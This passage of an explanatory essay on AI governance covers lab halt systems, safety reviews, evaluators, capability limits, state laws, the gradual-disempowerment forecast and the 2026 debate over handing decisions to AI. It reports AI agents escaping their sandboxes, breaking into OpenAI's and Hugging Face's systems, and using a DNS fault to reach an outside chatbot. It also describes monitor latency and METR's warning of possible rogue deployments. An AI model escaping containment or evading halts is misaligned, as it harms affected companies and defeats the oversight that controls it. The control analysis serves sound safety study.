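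Competition makes it harder for companies to stop and look for such flaws. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its model work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that a few days earlier Anthropic had said its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment.

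Relying on an AI system also increases what a company loses by switching it off. Counting only research that Claude led, switching it off would have interrupted under 1 per cent of the work covered by Anthropic's measure in February and about a quarter by August. A company can reduce the disruption by halting only its newest model and working with an older one, but the older model is slower, and rivals aren't limited to it.

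### OpenAI's pause and its halt system

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got past the barriers meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites this incident as background to the company's August controls, along with early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the company's critical threshold for hacking ability. The controls included a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning.

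A smaller escape followed on 20 September. An agent on a training task that involved searching found a fault in the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job about two and a half hours after that, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the November statement. The company then paused training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent layers of blocking.

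OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job that runs a model, and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Each job needs permission to keep using the model, and when someone marks a job for stopping, the system refuses that job's next request. The remaining delay comes from permissions that the system stores temporarily to save time. If Control Room breaks down, the models stop too. Knight Capital's staff, by contrast, had no procedure for halting a trading system that was losing millions of dollars a minute.

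A large group of agents can do a lot of work in 35 seconds. The Japanese report mentions that OpenAI used 10,000 agents together on a famous mathematics problem. That many agents can do nearly 100 hours of work between them in that time. Stopping them also doesn't recall messages they have sent or repair systems they have damaged.

The September timings suggest that the decision may be the slower part. It isn't clear how the two and a half hours were split between deciding to stop the job and stopping it, but a 35-second switch can shorten only the second step. OpenAI's solution is to let software act first. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that monitoring models can pause a job directly as well as raise an alert. This is sensible, because an unnecessary pause is usually easier to fix than an escape. But it gives AI some of the authority to stop a job,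 just as share markets let simpler software halt trading automatically.

Only OpenAI's staff and monitors can use the switch. At OpenAI's invitation, the security firm CrowdStrike helped investigate the July incident, and the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research examined the models' behaviour. That review covered one accident and gives outsiders no continuing right to test the switch.

Monitoring also has a running cost. SmarterX reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring, which aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour, needs roughly 20 per cent of the computing power used to run the models it monitors. OpenAI pays for this itself, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A rival that doesn't monitor its models could use that computing power for research.

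### Reviews before a model joins the staff

OpenAI also divides a model's life into research, staff use and public release, with a safety review before each move. The move from research to staff use matters most for the loop. A research model is isolated from the internet, but a model in staff use can reach the internet, employees' messages, and the company's source code and internal systems, so it can affect the tools that OpenAI will use to build its successor.

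Before that move, OpenAI tests whether the model gets around restrictions and how easily people can monitor it. One test replays records of earlier work by OpenAI's coding assistant to see what the new model would do. Other models help with the review, so it still depends partly on AI.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, people make the final decision, but they all work for or govern the company. An internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The committee is somewhat independent of the people who want to launch a model. Outsiders learn the reasons for a decision only if OpenAI publishes them.

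A stricter version would require researchers to justify training before it continues. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes written safety documentation for every frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because new abilities can appear unpredictably as models improve. The main drawback is the time the documentation takes, and researchers will be tempted to have a model write the case.

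### Outside evaluators with a badge and a laptop

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that leading AI companies give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to providing such access. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the share of research that Claude leads.

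METR's work gives some idea of what such evaluators can achieve. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR criticised a staff survey for its small sample and vague questions, among other things. It has also tested the most capable internal models at four companies. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning agents running on their own without people's knowledge.

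A company might not have published these findings about itself. In the November assessment of Anthropic, however, the company could remove any non-public information, and said it did so to avoid helping other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. This is a useful safeguard because it lets readers know that the public argument is incomplete. The weak point of the arrangement is that readers still have to rely on METR's judgement, since they can't see what METR saw.

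An evaluator with inside access can report a dangerous training run but can't stop it unless the company has agreed to grant that power. After reading the November assessment, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Her conclusion puts public pressure on Anthropic, but the company isn't required to act on it.

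Other industry leaders have proposed different checks. Elon Musk suggested giving competitors a week or two to review each new model, arguing that they have the knowledge and motive to find faults. They would also have a motive to delay a rival. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded standards body, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella wanted academics and many countries involved. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta objected to a coordinated slowdown, arguing that each company already has the responsibility and incentive to train its models safely. The July incident suggests that incentives alone are not enough, since OpenAI had strong reasons to avoid it.

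### Agreed limits on capability

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and its co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains the reasoning: a company that holds back alone can fall behind, but if several follow the same rules, each knows what its rivals must do. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. The proposal doesn't specify the threshold or how to pass the check.

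OpenAI suggested perplexity as one of the measures. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from large amounts of text. If a model always gave the correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity would be 4. Better models have lower perplexity. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so the two rise and fall together.

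Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve four days later. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it to set a limit. The most basic is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of what models can do. The figures below, reproduced in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), compare OpenAI models on loss and on an index of general capability.

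| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Similarly, three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Companies could alter the measured loss by changing the training mix or the test format. A cap on loss would also encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

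The objections to a limit based on loss alone are strong, but OpenAI proposed using perplexity alongside other tests, so the two sides are closer than they might appear. Checking compliance is the harder problem, because each company measures loss with its own code. Outsiders can therefore compare the slopes of the curves but not the levels. A common limit would need a common test, run by someone all the companies trust. Kaplan's broader measures would need this even more, because rating how much AI speeds up research requires access to a company's internal records.

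Such a limit binds only the companies that join, and any of them can leave. It has little effect until the leading company reaches it, and that company has the most to lose by waiting. Price bands avoid this problem because they bind every trader and a regulator approves them. OpenAI seems to accept that voluntary action may not be enough. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for governments to change companies' incentives and help with monitoring, but leaves the detailed proposals on pacing for later.

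### What three American states require

State laws create duties that companies can't drop at will. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and sets a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois has a similar law that takes effect at the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits, beginning in 2028.

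OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days. If a similar incident counted as reportable, a company could pause, investigate and resume training before California's 15-day reporting deadline. Under New York's deadline, officials would hear about it during the pause. If METR's doubling time holds, models' time horizons will grow about tenfold between annual audits in Illinois.

Most of these duties require companies to give information to the public or officials. None of them lets a state official stop a training run in progress. The duties are cheap to comply with, and a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 per cent of the revenue of any company New York's law covers. The audits may be the most valuable part, because the auditor's role doesn't depend on an invitation from the company.

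The laws also have to cover models that the public never uses. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company applies California's law, covers models it has released and, in some cases, internal ones that might evade oversight. Much of the loop runs on internal models, so how much of it the rules cover depends largely on how broadly companies and officials interpret "some cases".

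### Who holds the five rights

| Decision right | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Set the goal | The company's leaders and researchers, mainly through what training rewards |
| Take the single decision | Models for most code and much of the grading; people for research priorities and releases |
| Override or halt | The company's staff and, at OpenAI, monitoring models |
| Change or retire | The company, within the duties that states impose |
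| Contest or leave | Staff can object, report or resign; evaluators can publish what the company does not redact |

Staff at AI companies have the most practical means of contesting a decision, because they know what is happening and the companies need them. Several senior people in safety roles left OpenAI in 2026. Resigning can draw attention to a problem, but it also means the company loses someone who understood the problem and could have acted on it from inside.

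People outside have no comparable option. Cancelling a ChatGPT subscription doesn't reduce a person's exposure to an accident in OpenAI's research. Hugging Face couldn't have avoided the July break-in by declining to use the model responsible, because OpenAI had never released it.

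## The forecast of gradual disempowerment

People outside an AI company can't opt out of the risks of its research. Some researchers expect most of humanity to end up with similarly little say over the economy, culture and the state, as AI gradually replaces human participation in them. They call this gradual disempowerment. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set out the best-known version of this forecast in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think the process could end in human extinction even if no AI ever rebels.

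### The argument in six premises

1. Economies, cultures and governments now give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep them that way partly through explicit control, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because all three depend on human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
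4. Some existing incentives already harm people, and AI will follow those incentives more effectively than people do.
5. The losses spread, because power in one area can buy influence in another.
6. If the losses go far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may be unable even to keep themselves alive.

The forecast depends mainly on the economy's reliance on human labour. American consumers account for about 70 per cent of national spending, and workers have received around 60 per cent of national income for over a century. Companies therefore mostly make things for people, who can pay because other companies need their work. If AI does the work, people lose their wages, and companies start to serve whoever has the money instead.

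In culture, ideas would no longer need people to spread them. A creed that ruined its followers used to die out with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems can now write, recommend and respond to content, so a harmful idea could outlast the people it harms. Kulveit and colleagues give the small early example of Sydney, a moody, manipulative character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in 2023. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then make other companies' models adopt the character.

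The main mechanism for the state is tax. A rentier state gets much of its income from a source such as oil, so it needs less from its citizens and can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. A government funded by taxes on AI profits might be in the same position. If taxes on workers supply 80 per cent of a government's revenue, a month-long general strike costs it nearly 7 per cent of the year's revenue, compared with 0.4 per cent if they supply 5 per cent.

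The comparison with oil states can both overstate and understate the risk. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and remained one, so this kind of income doesn't destroy good institutions by itself. But even the richest oil state needs people to staff its police and army, and they can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Automated forces would remove that check too.

### How the losses could spread and become permanent

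A company that profits from replacing its staff can spend some of the money on lobbying against limits on automation, and weaker limits then bring it more profit. Kulveit and colleagues expect many such links between the economy, culture and the state, and they warn that repairing one area can damage another. For example, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would replace lost wages, but it would also make people rely on the government for their living when the government no longer relies on them.

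Whether these links produce a runaway loss depends on how much of each loss they pass on. Suppose people lose 10 points of economic influence, each economic point lost removes half a point of political influence, and each political point lost removes half an economic point in return. The total economic loss settles at about 13 points. If both links pass on 0.9 points, the loss settles at about 53. If they pass on 1 point or more, the loss continues until no influence is left. Nobody has measured these numbers, and the argument for catastrophe holds only if they are high.

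Competition makes each step harder to reverse. A company that checks its AI's decisions carefully will be slower than one that doesn't, and may lose its customers. Its board might keep the right to switch the AI off, but few boards will use that right if it costs a month's sales each time. Even before AI can do a job, expecting it to do so can make people dependent on it. A law firm that expects AI to do junior lawyers' work in five years has little reason to train juniors now, and will later need the AI because it didn't train them.

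Gradual disempowerment can happen even if each system does what its owner asked and each owner has a sensible reason for asking. It does not require an AI that seeks power. Similarly, choices that were sensible for each firm made the Flash Crash worse.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, and may even get richer, but control a shrinking share of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is wealthy. The same income can lead to either.

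| | Today | Relative | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the economy | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People's income | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| People's share of the economy | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Price of land, food and energy | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Amount of these that people could buy | 100 | 200 | 40 |

The difference comes from scarce resources. If AI operations can outbid people for land and energy, growth elsewhere won't keep necessities affordable.

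Relative disempowerment would be hard to notice, because living standards would still be rising. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever but little influence over the states they live in. Whether this would count as a catastrophe depends on how much people value influence over the future in addition to material comfort.

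### Could people keep their influence by owning capital?

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, finds the economic argument unconvincing. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he points out that when wages disappear, the income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Their AI systems could invest it for them. If AI systems did earn wages, copying would push those wages down to the cost of running the copies, and governments could tax whatever was left.

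This is a good reply to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose its income, but it does not show that people who own no capital would keep theirs. Suppose wages are 60 per cent of all income, and the richest tenth of people earn 30 per cent of the wages and own 80 per cent of the capital, so that they receive half of all income. If wages vanish and ownership stays the same, their share rises to 80 per cent, although humans still receive all income. Davidson accepts this, and expects a severe concentration of power among people instead of the disempowerment of everyone.

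Kulveit replied that ownership is less secure than it looks, because property rights depend on a state that enforces them. Davidson pointed out that they already depend on the state today, but one of Kulveit's co-authors explained that losing property would become more serious. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, whereas someone who lives entirely on investments can lose everything at once. I think this is the strongest reply, because it doesn't require AI to own anything.

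Owning the right assets is also hard when the economy changes quickly. English landowners began the industrial revolution rich and still lost ground to factory owners. In 2025 most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic. They should be able to invest once the companies sell shares to the public, but early investors will already have made much of the gain.

Kulveit also doubts that formal ownership or office would continue to give people real power. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. The example shows that formal and real power can separate, but not that this can happen unnoticed, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed in the process.

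### Would truthful AI advisers prevent it?

Davidson asks why, if developers learn to make AI that is honest and does what its users want, the people in charge would allow a disaster that their own advisers could foresee. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so few people would have to agree to prevent it. Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of all humans after alignment is solved is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

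The risk depends largely on whom the AI is aligned with. Kulveit expects a ministry's AI to serve the ministry's interests, which may differ from those of the minister and the public. For example, a benefits office might tell its AI to reduce overpayments. The AI could follow this instruction by making claims harder to complete, and nobody would have built it to represent the claimants' interests. Davidson replies that ministers would notice if such systems began to work against them, and would change the goals. Ministers seem able to do this but claimants do not, so the exchange again suggests that the concern is concentrated power.

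Good advice doesn't remove a conflict of interest. Suppose two rival companies decide each year whether to have people review their AI's decisions. If both do, each earns 5. If one stops, it earns 8 and the other earns 1. If both stop, each earns 3. An honest adviser asked to maximise either company's profit this year would tell it to stop.

Davidson expects repeated dealings between the companies to solve this problem, and they can. If each company keeps the review only for as long as its rival does, a company profits more by keeping it when it values next year's profit at least 60 per cent as much as this year's. The agreement fails if neither company can check what the other is doing, or if one expects to gain such a large lead that there will be no further dealings. The companies may also disagree about how to divide the gains from cooperating.

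Davidson built a stronger version of the forecast than he had expected. In it, about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller ones compete for customers who prefer flattering AI to truthful AI. People who rely on flattering AI get ahead of their neighbours and adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing. Those who want honest advice use less AI, so their share of the economy shrinks. Everyone can still get the truth, but too few people want it. However, Davidson doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long, because developers would put millions of AI systems to work on the problem.

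### Resistance while labour still counts

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse. People who lose their jobs or their influence usually organise. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks AI could divide societies into people who depend on it for their living and people it has displaced, and that the two groups could come into open conflict. Countries would also diverge, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions.

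The objection is right about the missing negative feedback, but Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and opinion, and that governments could use AI to predict and suppress unrest. They also warn that a country that limits AI may fall behind one that doesn't, so the most powerful economies might be those where people have the least influence.

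The historical cases suggest that timing matters. Screenwriters could bargain because studios still needed their scripts. The same strike would achieve little once studios could do without writers, so people's power to resist may be weakest when they most need it. This is also the best answer to Davidson's suggestion that society can deal with the problem as it emerges. Waiting would bring better information, but people might lose the bargaining power they need to act on it.

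### Did dependence on labour ever protect people?

A need for labour has often led to coercion instead of good government. Slave owners depended completely on the people they enslaved. After plague made workers scarce in fourteenth-century Europe, wages rose in England, but landlords in much of eastern Europe later bound peasants more tightly to the land. Conversely, modern governments support many pensioners who will never work again, partly because pensioners vote.

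Kulveit and colleagues concede that societies that needed people have still committed terrible crimes. They claim only that the need set a limit, because a system that failed to keep enough people alive and working eventually collapsed. Those crimes don't refute this weaker claim, but the claim also weakens the forecast. If votes, laws and moral beliefs were much of the reason governments treated people decently, rather than just keeping enough of them alive and working, they might still have some of that effect after the need for labour has gone.

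The influence of votes on policy is disputed. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites, the citizens generally lost. If that is right, people start with less explicit control than the first premise suggests, so they have less of it to lose but also less to rely on.

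### When would the loss be permanent?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) stresses that delegating a decision isn't the same as losing control of it. The paper counts disempowerment as permanent only when people have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and have no realistic way to get it back. A society that hands most decisions to AI but can still replace the systems hasn't reached that point. Anyone making the forecast therefore has to explain why recovery would fail as well as why influence would decline.

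In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux gives three reasons people might be unable to take back control from AI. The AI systems would have to agree to give it back, people might no longer have the skills to take over, and removing AI from so many institutions would be very costly. The last two reasons would apply even if the AI systems agreed. A clinic has the same problem on a smaller scale if its doctors can no longer manage without their polyp detector.

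Boudreaux and the mathematician Alvin Moon have modelled the decline using social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. They track who belongs to decisive coalitions, groups whose members get their way if they agree. On a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members are decisive, so an all-human committee has ten decisive trios. Replacing one person with an AI leaves four all-human trios, replacing a second leaves one, and replacing a third leaves none. People would still hold a majority after the second replacement, but could use it only if they all agreed.

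AI can also gain influence without a vote by choosing which options people see. If it cuts forty proposals to three, the committee can vote freely and never learn about the other thirty-seven. Boudreaux calls this agenda control. The person who set the threshold had the same power over the supervisor who saw only twenty cases a day.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, simulates a government that keeps moving money and staff from long-term planning to the latest crisis. As it loses the capacity to question AI decisions, it delegates more of them. In the simulation, this capacity falls below the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years. Guaranteed attention for serious problems and formal ways to contest decisions delay this to between 25 and 35 years but don't prevent it. These dates follow from the equations Sahoo chose and aren't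 forecasts from data. The simulation suggests that a right to contest decisions needs trained people to exercise it, and that a budget cut can remove those people even if the right itself remains.

### Evidence for and against the forecast

A long fall in labour's share of national income would support the premise that AI is replacing human work. Rising wages would be only weak evidence against it, because in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first, then collapse before AI can do everything. This makes the forecast hard to refute early on.

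A better test would use places where the labour share has already fallen a long way. If their governments still respond to ordinary citizens as much as before, that would be evidence against the claim that influence depends on labour. If they respond less, researchers could then check whether the largest owners and top officials still get what they want. Davidson's account implies that they would, while Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose control eventually too.

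Kulveit and colleagues propose further measures, including AI's share of national output, how much AI systems spend without supervision, the proportion of popular content that people create and the complexity of new laws. Some of these would need definitions before anyone could measure them. For instance, if a manager approves an AI's plan after two minutes' thought, it isn't obvious whether the manager or the AI made the decision.

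Boudreaux would also track how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many tasks each system handles. Organisations could start recording these now. But a falling override rate might only mean that the AI has improved, and the rate would not measure agenda control, because people can't override a choice they never saw. Planted errors and random checks of rejected options would help with both problems. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new models affect human decision-making.

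The largest existing data set provides little evidence about the forecast. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, measured whether conversations with Claude could distort people's beliefs, judgements or actions. Someone can see the world accurately and act on her own values while having no influence over her government, so low rates of distortion don't refute the forecast. The researchers suggest that distortion could contribute to disempowerment because teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone. If the AI distorts what those teams value, more of the economy and culture will reflect values that nobody chose. The X feed experiment shows that software can shift some political opinions, but not that the shifts add up to a lasting loss of influence.

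Gradual disempowerment also lacks an agreed definition, so people with the same data can disagree about whether it has begun. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework to define it even within the narrower field of military AI, and suggests studies that follow the same systems over time.

### Proposed remedies

Measuring human influence is the least controversial remedy, but it changes nothing by itself. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest limiting AI's role. Laws could require human oversight of critical decisions and restrict the assets that AI systems may own, and taxes on AI revenue could pay for people to keep taking part in important work. Such limits give up some of AI's benefits, so companies have a reason to evade them and countries a reason not to adopt them. Kulveit and colleagues expect them to be mostly stopgaps.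 A stopgap could still be valuable if it preserved people's bargaining power while they looked for a better solution.

Other proposals would strengthen human institutions, for example by making democratic processes faster and more representative, or by requiring that people can understand AI-written laws without help. Sahoo would reserve some major decisions for human deliberation, even where AI is better at them, because people lose the ability to deliberate if they never do it. Sahoo would also protect the budgets of long-term institutions from each new crisis, and restrict corporate political spending so that a loss of human influence in the economy doesn't spread to the state. These measures are deliberately inefficient, and voters may resent that during an emergency.

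AI delegates would take the opposite approach by helping people keep up. A citizen with two free hours a month can't read 400 government consultations, but a delegate could read them all and object on her behalf. This would give her something closer to requisite variety. But she would then depend on the delegate and need some way to check that it represented her faithfully, and its developer would have some influence over how it did so. If wealthy people could buy better delegates, everyone else might find it even harder to keep up.

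Kulveit and colleagues admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. Zvi Mowshowitz, who welcomed their paper in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, doesn't know of a good solution either and calls the known options horrible. Davidson would postpone most of the work until the problem is clearer and focus now on misaligned AI and on people who might use AI to seize power. Some measures make sense on either view, particularly spreading ownership of capital and keeping police and soldiers who can refuse an illegal order.

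### The five rights at an early and a late stage

The late stage has two columns because the dispute over who would end up with power is still open.

| Decision right | Early stage | Late stage, if everyone loses influence | Late stage, if a few people keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | Voters, consumers, owners and officials | Nobody in practice; competition between institutions determines it | A small group of owners and officials |
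| Take the single decision | People, often with AI advice; AI in routine cases | AI systems | AI systems acting for that group |
| Override or halt | Managers, officials and courts | People on paper, but at a cost they can't bear | The group |
| Change or retire | Legislatures and owners | People on paper, but they depend on the systems to live | The group |
| Contest or leave | People can sue, vote, strike, change jobs or move | People can complain, but have no labour to withdraw and few places to go | The same for everyone outside the group |

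The two late stages would feel similar to most people, but in the last column somebody could still change course, so the rest would at least know whom to persuade or remove. In the other column, replacing every leader might make little difference, because the new leaders would face the same competition and depend on the same systems.

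## The 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, leading figures in AI argued publicly about whether people should ever deliberately hand final decision-making authority to AI systems. Such a handover would differ from gradual disempowerment, which would happen without anyone choosing it. The argument soon became mixed with a narrower one about what Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, believe.

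### What people mean by handover

In October the essayist Scott Alexander, whom many AI researchers read, distinguished two ideas that critics often combine (summarised by Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). Successionism holds that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth, even at the expense of human interests, and almost everyone in AI safety opposes it. Handoverism puts human interests first, but holds that aligned AI systems might serve those interests best if they were in control. Alexander finds handoverism plausible and describes several versions, including "President Claude" and "Night Watchman". In the most extreme, "God", people would ask an AI to arrange the world as it saw fit, once they were satisfied that it was fully aligned.

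Expecting a handover is different from wanting one. Much of the confusion in November came from people who treated the two as the same.

### How the dispute unfolded

On 11 November 2026 the writer Ruxandra Teslo published *Handing over humanity*, an essay about attitudes she had come across since moving to San Francisco three weeks earlier. She describes an unnamed man at a big AI lab who expected a benevolent AI to rule everyone. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and he feared extinction more. Teslo objected that it was hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it.

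She estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the labs held some version of the view, as did a higher share of people in core roles inside the labs. Her estimate is a newcomer's impression from conversations, and it seems to include people who are merely resigned to a handover.

A week later Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, published *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay adapted from a Harvard lecture. He was giving his own views, not OpenAI's. The Harvard Crimson covered the lecture in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball said the industry had largely accepted that AI would take increasing control of companies and governing bodies, because people thought it inevitable rather than good. He rejected this, and pointed out that believers five or ten years ago would have expected today's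 AI to cause far more unemployment than it has. That is fair evidence that they misjudged the speed of change, but not its direction. Ball conceded that he might be wrong, particularly if autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors.

Two executives at rival companies also spoke out, though neither named Anthropic. At a New York Times conference that month, OpenAI's Sam Altman called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

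*AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 25 November, cited unnamed people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions. They said that some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. A company spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

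Amodei replied the same day that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI, and that it was absurd to suggest he did. He opposed letting AI govern but was more open to letting it complete particular tasks. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that he also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him about the slogans. Axios stood by its report.

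The Axios report and the denial can both be true. The headline used the phrase "surrendering human free will," while the article described a transfer of *some* decision-making power. The article reported that some employees supported handing over authority, and Amodei can speak only for himself. The evidence also varies in quality.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Some Anthropic employees favour handing authority to superintelligent AI in many cases | Unnamed people familiar with internal discussions |
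| Anthropic once described its vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box" | A product slide several years old, disclosed in a lawsuit |
| "Life-critical, safety-critical" decisions should go to AI | Amodei, in an interview in February 2026 |
| AI might distribute resources according to what it thinks people should be rewarded for | Amodei, in a 2024 essay, as one possible future economy |
| People should stay in charge in many cases, even if they decide worse | Amodei, in earlier public remarks |
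| Handing governance to AI is "a terrible idea" | Amodei, on 25 November 2026 |

The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei didn't address his earlier remarks on the subject. Williams (2026) included this omission in a longer criticism posted on the forum LessWrong on 5 December, *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, which argues that it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. One co-founder, Tom Brown, spoke of an expected "handoff" in a 2025 interview. But colleagues' statements are weak evidence of Amodei's own view, and Brown may have been predicting a handoff rather than endorsing one. Amodei's 2024 essay is better evidence for Williams's argument, although Amodei presented the economy it describes as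 a possibility and added that the way it distributes resources could derive from human values.

In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes a broader criticism. He thinks most AI companies know that a handover is unwanted but have no better plan, and that the alternatives people suggest are either worse or too unstable to last. The only exception he knows of is not building superintelligence. If he is right, Altman and Wang have the same problem as Amodei, because all three of their companies are developing more capable AI.

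### What the public thinks

Williams says that handover is extremely unpopular with the general public. The polls in Castro's account cover related questions, so they can't confirm this. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 57 per cent of Americans opposed a data centre in their community, and 77 per cent worried that data centres would raise electricity costs. A University of Southern California survey released in November found broad support for more oversight of AI.

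Someone can dislike a data centre because of the noise and still trust an AI doctor. A useful poll would include separate questions about AI that drives cars, AI that decides who gets benefits and AI that writes laws, and would specify whether people could reverse each arrangement. Politicians are already taking positions without such a poll. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, said that week that God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

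### The case for handing decisions over

Supporters often start with self-driving cars. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If AI drivers could reduce that to 8,000, keeping human drivers would mean 32,000 more deaths a year. Many of the dead would be passengers and pedestrians who had no say in who was driving. Supporters argue that once AI can demonstrably prevent deaths better than any person, refusing to let it decide is irrational and perhaps unethical.

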